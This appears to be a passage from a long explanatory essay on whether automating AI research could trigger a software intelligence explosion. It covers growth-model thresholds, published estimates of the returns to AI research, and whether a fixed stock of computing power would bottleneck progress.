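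Economists had found the same effect in models of the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that models like Jones's generally produce explosive growth once an economy can reinvest output to increase its labour, for example by building more AI workers. Human history offers a partial precedent. In 1993, Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. This is consistent with a loop in which people produce ideas that allow the world to support more people.

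The derivation depends on L = C × A, which omits human researchers and has no separate term for the chips that experiments need. A should also measure how much the compute needed to run AI has fallen, but the usual estimates measure the fall in compute needed to train it, and the two may fall at different rates. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls this a model of a "labour explosion", because the AI workers grow in number but not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on raising their intelligence. That is reasonable unless something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, holds the research back.

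### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over all the research when A is doubling every six months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so it divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor.

With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, that factor is about 1.15. The first four doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months, and the eleventh takes 1.5 months. Because each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before, the formula completes infinitely many doublings and reaches infinity after 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months.

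With λ = 0.3, each doubling instead takes longer than the one before. The first takes 6 months, the next three take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1, and the eleventh takes 24. The table compares these cases with two others.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Exponent of A (1 + λ − β) | Eleventh doubling | First eleven doublings together | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 24 months | 145 months | never |
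| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 66 months | never |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 months | 36 months | after 46 months |
| 0.14 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 4.5 months | 58 months | after 219 months |

The process with λ = 0.3 slows down but never stops. Efficiency grows 3.7-fold in the first year and still grows by 48 per cent in the tenth. After ten years it is about a thousand times its starting level, compared with a million times if the original pace had continued, and after twenty years it is about 16,000 times. When r is below 1, percentage growth will therefore fall, but progress could remain rapid for a long time.

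The last two rows have the same r, 1.4, but very different speeds. When λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the formula reaches infinity in under four years, but when both exponents are a fifth as large, it takes about 18 years. The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference λ − β determines how quickly the doubling times change, so knowing r alone isn't enough to tell whether to expect a fast takeoff.

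Adding chips also affects speed, but not the threshold. If the laboratory with λ = 0.3 doubles its compute once at the start, its first doubling of A takes 4.9 months instead of 6. Each later doubling then takes longer than the one before, as it would without the new chips.

### Two meanings of r

Ord writes the basic equation as "rate of improvement = k × A^r", so his r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Other work on AI research uses r for the ratio λ/β, which is what r means here. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but they differ at every other value unless β is 1. The exponent equals 1 + β × (ratio − 1), so a ratio of 1.4 gives an exponent of 1.2 when β is 0.5 and only 1.04 when β is 0.1.

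The exponent is the better guide to the shape of the curve. At an exponent of 0, A gains the same absolute amount every year, so growth is linear. At one half, A grows with the square of time. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Any constant exponent above 1 gives a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical at a finite date.

### When AI does only part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which doesn't require full automation. Higher efficiency affects further improvement in two ways. It has a direct effect, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. It also has an effect through the core loop, in which more capable models find more improvements, and the strength of that path is the product of its two elasticities. Progress in efficiency accelerates, with outside inputs fixed, if

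direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvement) > 1

In Jones's model, the direct effect is 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the path through capability must contribute more than 0.5 for growth to accelerate. Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.2 per cent. The path then contributes 0.4, the total is 0.9, and growth slows. If models become more useful for research and the second effect rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, the path contributes 0.6, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates. With full automation, the path contributes λ, so the condition is again that λ must exceed β.

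The condition can also be written in terms of r. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises research effort by some percentage, r times that percentage has to exceed 1. When AI does everything, 1 per cent more efficiency means 1 per cent more effort, so r only has to exceed 1. But if 1 per cent more efficiency adds just 0.4 per cent to research effort, because people and experiments supply the rest, r has to exceed 2.5. An estimate of r above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate under full automation, but it doesn't show that AI progress is already self-sustaining.

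*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive. It also includes the extra research funding that comes from higher output. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, so the outcome depends on more than a sector's own r.

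### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at the same kind of threshold by asking what happens to a small improvement over successive rounds of development. His "recursive reproduction number" resembles the k of Fermi's reactor:

reproduction number = (feedback gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

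The feedback gain is how much a more capable AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share that gets through is the part of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches a successor system. This share can be low for a highly autonomous AI if most of its work fails evaluation, and high for a laboratory full of human reviewers if they work efficiently. Small improvements lead to larger ones when the feedback gain multiplied by this share is above 1, and to smaller ones when it is below 1.

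In the simple model of fully automated research, the reproduction number is the same as the returns ratio. If we measure progress in doublings of A, the gain that gets through is λ and the rate at which research gets harder is β, so the reproduction number is λ/β.

Burtsev illustrates the threshold with a simulation on a capability scale that runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of current methods. He puts broad human-level competence at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AI reaches these marks after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback, which keeps the reproduction number below 1 throughout, it reaches them after about 21 and 74 years. With somewhat stronger feedback, the number rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls back before AI reaches human level. AI still reaches the two marks after about 13 and 25 years, because it keeps the lead it gained. With the strongest feedback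 he tries, AI reaches both marks within five years.

Burtsev chose these parameters to show different kinds of behaviour and doesn't present the dates as forecasts. In his model, feedback too weak to sustain acceleration still brings superintelligence 22 years closer, so feedback can matter even when the reproduction number is below 1. He also notes that when the number is just above 1, amplification is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

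A group of laboratories can also pass the threshold when none of them would pass it alone. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a number of 1.1. In Burtsev's scenario for an open ecosystem, three developers who are individually below the threshold share improvements freely. They go from human level to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for more secretive laboratories, even though they put 20 per cent less effort into research. These numbers are also illustrative, but they make Hanson's idea of an economy-wide takeoff precise.

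### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The exponent in a growth equation depends on what A measures. In chess, the Elo scale is logarithmic, so if programs gain 50 Elo points a year, their rating grows linearly while their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. The same progress therefore has an exponent of 0 if A is the rating and 1 if A is the odds. Ord warns that when papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, the difference may come from the scales they use.

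A change of scale can turn acceleration into slowdown. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continues, the measure grows super-exponentially, but its logarithm grows only with the square of time, so the logarithm's percentage growth falls every month. Two people who agree on every test result could therefore disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating because they use different scales.

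The scale chosen for capability cancels out of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, but the condition is for efficiency to accelerate. For capability to accelerate, the total must still be at least 1 after adding a term for how the effect of efficiency on capability changes as efficiency rises. If each gain in efficiency adds less capability than the last, efficiency can accelerate while capability does not.

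Claims of a singularity depend less on the choice of measurement scale than claims of acceleration do. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so the choice between Elo points and odds makes no difference. The choice of scale does matter when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't.

METR's time horizon can rise to infinity even if a model's error rate falls at a steady pace. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. If that chance is 4 per cent, the model completes half of all tasks that last 17 hours, so its time horizon is 17 hours. At 3 per cent the horizon is 23 hours, at 2 per cent it is 34, and at 1 per cent it is 69. At zero the model never fails, so the horizon is infinite.

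Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity there, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he used. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model is perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests. The model might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation.

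Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not give a model skills whose results nobody has a clear way to score, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers. A singularity in A could therefore leave AI below human level at some kinds of work.

### Why an elasticity above 1 does not prove a singularity

The worked example reaches infinity because it assumes that the exponent stays at 1.2 forever. Researchers can measure the elasticity only over the range they have observed. A curve reaches infinity at a finite date only if the times for all future doublings add up to a finite total.

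Suppose each doubling takes 6 months divided by its number in the sequence, so the first takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1.5. The eleventh takes about 16 days, and the first eleven together take 18 months, half as long as in the case with λ = 0.7. But the total time grows without limit as doublings are added. A hundred doublings take 31 months, and a thousand take 45. So A is finite at every date, even though growth accelerates throughout.

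This is roughly the behaviour that Ord finds when the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A). The elasticity always stays above 1 but keeps moving closer to it. He thinks such a formula is plausible if each AI researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Kurzweil had preferred the same formula because it avoids an infinity. But it requires a fairly exact balance, which duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily upset. Real improvements also arrive in separate rounds, which makes a singularity harder to reach than it is in continuous equations.

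The elasticity can also fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two processes whose computing costs add together, where AI is good at improving only one. Suppose each accounts for half the cost. When AI makes its process ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 100 to 55, and another tenfold gain brings it only to 50.5. A 1 per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent at the start, but by only 0.09 per cent after the first tenfold gain. A loop that began above the threshold could therefore drop below it while the AI was still making excellent progress on the process it could improve.

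An elasticity below 1 today also doesn't rule out a later explosion, because returns might rise once AI can do more of the research or finds a new approach. Ord concludes that a value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is some evidence against it, but that neither is conclusive without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Knowing whether the elasticity is rising or falling would also help.

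Measurement error makes the problem worse near the threshold. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, the eleventh doubling takes 5.2 months if λ is 0.52 and 6.9 months if λ is 0.48. The formula reaches infinity in about 36 years with the higher value and never does with the lower one. Telling these two futures apart would require measuring λ to within a few hundredths and assuming it stays constant for decades.

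## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists estimated the returns ratio r for other technologies before anyone estimated it for AI. They compare how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Most estimates for AI and related software lie between 0.8 and 4, on both sides of the threshold at 1.

### Ideas getting harder to find outside AI

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In every case, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity, the growth each researcher generates, was falling sharply. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an early version of the paper, gives their overall finding that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

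Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives Bloom and colleagues' r for the whole US economy as about 0.32. At that value, doubling productivity takes nearly nine times as much research effort. If effort doubles every 13 years, productivity doubles about every 41 years. Epoch AI repeated the calculation and got a lower median estimate of 0.25, which means each doubling takes sixteen times the effort. If AI research had returns this low, automating it would not make progress accelerate if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

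But ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. For example, Bloom and colleagues, whom Thorstad cites, found an 18-fold increase in the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law, which is a little over four doublings of effort. Chip density doubled about 20 times over four decades, so r for chips is nearly 5.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite similar figures from Davidson's earlier work. For each doubling of cumulative research spending, the price of computing power halved about seven times over the long run, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these figures may be too high because they count all savings as the result of research, when chip manufacturing also got cheaper through practice and larger scale.

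Falling research productivity shows only that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is above zero. The value of r is about 15 times as large for chips as for the whole economy, so neither figure is much of a guide to its value for AI.

### Comparing two growth rates

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two effects in Jones's equation cancel out, and r is simply the ratio of two growth rates:

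r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

These are logarithmic growth rates, so the easiest way to use the formula is to count doublings. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. A quantity that triples has doubled 1.58 times.

The formula is exact only when progress is steady. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true r is 1, and a laboratory's effort and efficiency have both been growing about 1.7-fold a year. If the laboratory then starts tripling its effort every year, efficiency still grows about 1.7-fold a year at first, so dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's gives 0.5. Under Jones's equation, efficiency then grows faster, and after five years the ratio has risen to 0.94. If the laboratory had instead slowed the growth of its effort, the ratio would have been too high.

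Cunningham and colleagues think past algorithmic progress has been steady enough for the formula to serve as a benchmark. They don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development, because growth would then no longer be steady. The method is therefore best suited to estimating r before a takeoff and can't track it during one.

Researchers also measure effort differently. Some count the work done in a given year, while Eth and Davidson count all the work a field has ever done. The choice makes little difference if effort has grown exponentially for a long time, because the running total then doubles as often as the yearly amount.

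### Chess and four other kinds of software

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published estimates of the returns to research for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program. Whenever developers change the program, they estimate how many Elo points the change adds. Erdil and his co-authors converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. This gave them a detailed record of efficiency over time. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

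The estimated r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so the data suggest a slowdown but don't rule out acceleration. Because tests also use computing time, the estimate measures the return to more testing, not the return to more thinking with the same number of tests.

In the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. They estimated r with Bayesian methods, starting with a wide range of possible values for the exponents and giving more weight to those that fitted the data. Because they had only one data point for each field, they couldn't check how well the equation described progress from year to year.

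The central estimates, which Eth and Davidson report, were all above 1:

- 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources
- 1.4 for computer vision
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together

None of these estimates was significantly different from 1. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval ran from 0.8 to 2.4, a range that covers very different outcomes. Suppose AI takes over all the research when efficiency is doubling every month, the number of chips is fixed, and no work is duplicated. The eleventh doubling would then take nearly six months with an r of 0.8, about four days with an r of 1.4, and about 13 hours with an r of 2.4. It would be unrealistic to expect a laboratory to double its efficiency overnight, but all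 three values of r are within the interval.

The computer vision data measured the computation needed to train a system rather than to run it, and the reinforcement learning data measured how much experience a system needed. For computer vision, the difference may not matter much. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis in which the computation needed to run image-recognition systems halved every 15 months and the computation needed to train them halved every 16.

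Epoch AI gave the most weight to chess because it had the best data, and called the result weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson gave more weight to computer vision, despite its poorer data, because the chess engine Epoch AI studied, a version of Stockfish, didn't use deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Both choices are defensible.

### Language models, and what efficiency leaves out

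Eth and Davidson also collected measurements of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. The table gives the time in which efficiency doubled.

| Task | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | running the system | 15 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | training | 16 months |
| Language translation | training | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go | training | 4 months |
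| Playing the video game Dota | training | 25 days |
| Large language models, 2012–2023 | training | 8 months |
| Large language models, since November 2021 | cost of running the model | 3.6 months |

The translation and game-playing figures are rougher than the others and cover shorter periods. Even the eight-month figure for language models, which rests on much more data, has a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson think eight months understates progress because it leaves out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, and that 3.6 months overstates it because the cost of running a model also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. They settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running, which is fourfold growth a year.

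To estimate r, they start from Epoch AI's figures and add a very rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median efficiency of these algorithms on large problems grew by 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of around 4. They advise particular caution with this figure because few programmers do research on algorithms.

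They then raise their estimate to account for two kinds of progress that these measurements miss. One is post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first stage of training, such as fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training was worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. The two gains multiply to give 8.4-fold growth a year, or 3.1 doublings instead of 1.5, which doubles r if effort is unchanged.

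That last condition may not hold. Post-training of language models was a small field until recently, so effort in it probably grew faster than effort in AI research as a whole. Counting the gains from post-training without counting the growth in effort behind them would make the estimate of r too high.

The other adjustment is for new capabilities, and Eth and Davidson think it could also be as large as a factor of two. ChatGPT's predecessor could already produce fluent text, but further training made it far better at holding a useful conversation. Measuring how much compute a model needs to reach an old level of performance misses most of that improvement. Eth and Davidson therefore count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would.

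This definition is sensible once AI does all the research. Before then, as they admit, the size of a unit of software is unclear, so their factor of two is a judgement. Ho and Parker Whitfill point out in their 2025 essay on the software intelligence explosion that measuring output by intelligence could instead lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the efficiency figures.

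Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r lies between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They lower this to roughly 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill made two estimates of r for language models. The first measured research effort by the number of published papers, and its central value was above 1 and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The second used figures from a single company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and Ho and Whitfill attributed two-thirds of research effort to computing and one-third to staff. Effort on that measure grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency grew threefold, which gives an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort therefore moved the estimate from above the threshold of 1 to below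 it.

### The calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation in September 2026, using figures for the leading laboratories in general. They took from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues the estimate that efficiency triples each year.

To estimate the growth of research effort, they average the growth rates of staff, experimental compute and the inference compute used for research, weighting each by its share of spending. If a laboratory could make more progress by moving a dollar from salaries to chips, it would do so until the last dollar spent on each bought the same progress. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in effort from having 1 per cent more of it. Laboratories may not allocate their money this well, but their budgets at least reflect how valuable they think each input is.

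The figure of two- to threefold yearly growth in laboratory staff comes from Epoch AI's data and from work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. The world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues round both to a tripling. Efficiency and effort then grow at the same rate, so

r = 1.58 doublings of efficiency a year ÷ 1.58 doublings of effort a year = 1

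This puts r exactly on the threshold, but only because both growth rates were rounded to the same number. Other estimates of efficiency growth give quite different values of r.

The lowest estimates come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who in 2025 put yearly progress in pretraining, a model's first stage of training, at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Also in 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated yearly progress at 3.5-fold for the whole process of making a model. Cunningham and colleagues give the highest figure, tenfold a year for the whole process, citing Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The table shows what each figure implies if effort triples every year.

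| Yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | Source | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, largest models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | pretraining | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | whole process | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | whole process | Ho (2026) | 2.1 |

The figures for the whole process match the effort figures better, because a laboratory's staff and chips work on post-training as well as pretraining, and this is a reason to lean towards the lower rows of the table. But the gap between 3.5-fold and tenfold is large, and outsiders have had to guess how much computation went into most leading models since 2024.

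Uncertainty about staff and chips matters much less. Suppose salaries make up a third of research spending, roughly their share of the cost of training leading models in an Epoch AI study. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year, effort grows 2.8-fold when staff double each year and 3.2-fold when they triple. With efficiency tripling each year, r is 1.07 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

AI models' own contribution to research effort is harder to include, because no laboratory publishes what it spends on inference for research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this contribution is still small. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the contribution could soon matter. If that use of AI averaged 5 per cent of research spending over the six months, total effort more than doubled in that time, whereas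 tripling every year would have meant only a 1.7-fold increase. If efficiency kept tripling yearly, the ratio would drop to about 0.7. But the ratio would probably understate r, because progress is not steady when effort changes this abruptly.

### Problems with the data

More precise growth rates would not settle r, because it is unclear whether the method measures the right quantities. For one thing, researchers and computing power have increased together. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, crediting all the progress in efficiency to staff gives an r of 1.3, while crediting it all to computing gives 0.85. The company's record fits both accounts, but only under the first would a laboratory make faster progress by adding millions of AI researchers and no chips. Epoch AI raised the same problem in 2024, noting that hardware and software had improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps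 because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas.

Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort. A company's total staff includes people who do no research, and the number of people publishing papers doesn't show how good they are or how much they work. Both measures miss ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and this technique owes much to computer vision research.

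Counting outside research would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research inside the laboratories. If half of the relevant effort is outside the laboratories and grows by 30 per cent a year, while effort inside triples, total effort roughly doubles each year. Efficiency triples over the same period, so r is 1.6 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill mention a possible reply, that outside ideas may be much less useful because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models.

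Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of it does. Laboratories filter the text they train models on and buy exercises and practice environments. If half of the yearly doublings in efficiency came from data that a laboratory had bought, research would account for 1.7-fold growth a year instead of threefold, and r would be 0.5 instead of 1.

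An explosion could happen even if Millidge is right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering text gives a one-time boost, but that AI might help build many practice environments. In that case, automated research could produce better data, though the estimate of r would still need to include the cost of making it.

The equation may not describe a software intelligence explosion well. Jones built his model for an economy in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers could grow many thousandfold in a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They regard this as unrealistic and hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either one alone. This may be true,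 because the data constrain the ratio more directly, but a poor fit is still a reason to distrust the model's forecasts far outside the range of the data.

### Experiments that could give better answers

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already got most of what they can from historical data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They propose three kinds:

- **Measuring the contribution of data.** Researchers would vary the algorithms and the training data separately, to see how much of the progress comes from each.
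- **Randomizing computing budgets.** Researchers would receive different amounts of computing power at random. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, a shortage of chips would be less likely to hold back automated research.
- **Testing improvements at larger scales.** Researchers would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, cheap experiments could replace many expensive ones.

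Randomizing budgets would be the most direct way to separate the effects of staff and chips, which grow together, because it would change one while holding the other fixed. But it would be expensive, since each team would need enough time and computing power to produce useful research. Tests at the largest scale cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from an experiment that randomized the amounts of labour and experimental compute. They suggested using AI workers instead of people to make it cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help to estimate λ, the immediate effect of more effort, but not β, which depends on how much harder the next improvements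 are to find after the team has made the first ones.

Researchers have made progress on parts of this programme. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of small and large models addresses the question of scale. A test that METR published in July 2026 examined the returns to spending more on AI research agents, though it didn't randomize budgets. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

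This was one task, and METR drew the agents' curve from a single run, so the result can't be used to estimate r for AI research. It does cast doubt on an assumption behind all the estimates, that extra AI effort will have the same returns as the human effort in the historical data. On NanoGPT, returns to spending on agents diminished much faster than returns to spending on people. If that is also true of research in general, an r measured from human researchers is too high for the agents of 2026, though later systems may not have the same weakness.

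## Whether a fixed stock of computing power would hold progress back

A laboratory that automates its research can multiply its researchers much faster than its chips. Estimates of r combine the two into a single quantity of research effort, which matters little for past data because both grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, only the AI labour would grow. Researchers usually test a new training method by training a model with it, so a million AI researchers sharing the chips that once served a few thousand people might achieve little more than those people did. Running the AI researchers would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

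Whether this objection succeeds depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' pay and laboratories respond by using 2 per cent more of it per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely replace the other. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, so whichever is scarce limits the result. At a σ of 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

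The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix becomes. If K is experimental compute, L is research labour and both have equal weight, then

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to

research effort = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)

When experimental compute (K) and labour (L) are both 1, research effort is also 1. If L rises to 1,000 while K stays at 1, effort rises to 1.998. Effort can't exceed 2 however much labour is added, because 1/L can't fall below zero. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies effort by about 32, and effort has no upper limit. The table shows how much research effort rises when experimental compute is fixed.

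| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The result also depends on how much weight experiments have. If they have two-thirds of the weight instead of half, unlimited labour raises effort by only 50 per cent when σ is 0.5, and a thousandfold increase in labour raises it tenfold when σ is 1.

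### What a bottleneck does to the threshold

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this formula into Jones's equation to work out when progress accelerates with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, AI labour eventually supplies almost all the research input, and progress accelerates under the familiar condition that r exceeds 1.

If σ is exactly 1, a 1 per cent rise in labour raises effort by only 1 per cent times labour's share, so r has to exceed 1 divided by that share. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates from spending that labour's share is about a third. The threshold for r is then 3, and all the paper's estimates of r for AI fall below it.

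If σ is below 1, the fixed chips cap research effort. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion without AI.

A ceiling on effort still allows a large one-time speed-up. With σ at 0.8, effort can rise at most sixteenfold, which would make progress about seven times as fast if λ is 0.7. Progress would then gradually slow as ideas became harder to find. A compute bottleneck could therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration but still allow several years of progress in a single year.

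### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. They had only 27 observations because not every company existed for the whole period.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over these years, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, so when the relative price of compute halved, the laboratories used about six times as much of it per employee. By this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

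But the laboratories were also training much larger models. If researchers have to test their ideas on models close in size to the best ones, a laboratory with ten times the compute and a leading model that takes ten times the compute to train can run no more tests than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies didn't replace experiments with staff. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

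The 95 per cent ranges of the two estimates don't overlap, even after allowing for errors in the data. The first runs from roughly 1.3 to 3.9, and the second goes no higher than about 0.7. So the disagreement comes mainly from what counts as an experiment.

Both estimates also rest on a weak measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This particularly weakens the second estimate, because a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio varied. If experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that year, as Epoch AI later estimated, the ratio was nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would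 do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

The first estimate also depends on the method. It falls to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar across these checks, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold in their theory. In practice the difference may be small, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 allows research effort to grow about 300-fold before it levels off.

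Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first uses better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. A year later, both co-wrote the 2026 economics paper, in which Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and point out that nobody has established whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. The two versions assume opposite answers to that question, so the data alone can't settle it.

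### Davidson's replies

One of Davidson's answers to the objection is that estimates of σ from other industries may not apply to AI. Before Whitfill and Wu, the main estimate in this debate came from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of labour and capital in manufacturing plants. A machine operator produces nothing without a machine, but a researcher without a free chip can still reanalyse old results or design a better test. Davidson is right to distrust the comparison, but discarding it only leaves σ unknown and doesn't show that it is high.

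The history of AI is more informative than evidence from manufacturing. Suppose σ had been 0.5 while a laboratory's staff grew tenfold and its compute a thousandfold. Research effort would have risen about 20-fold, only twice as much as if compute had also grown tenfold, so laboratories would have had little reason to pay for the further hundredfold increase. They kept buying compute, which suggests that raw compute and labour are not such strong complements. But this argument is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, because larger models may have absorbed most of the extra compute.

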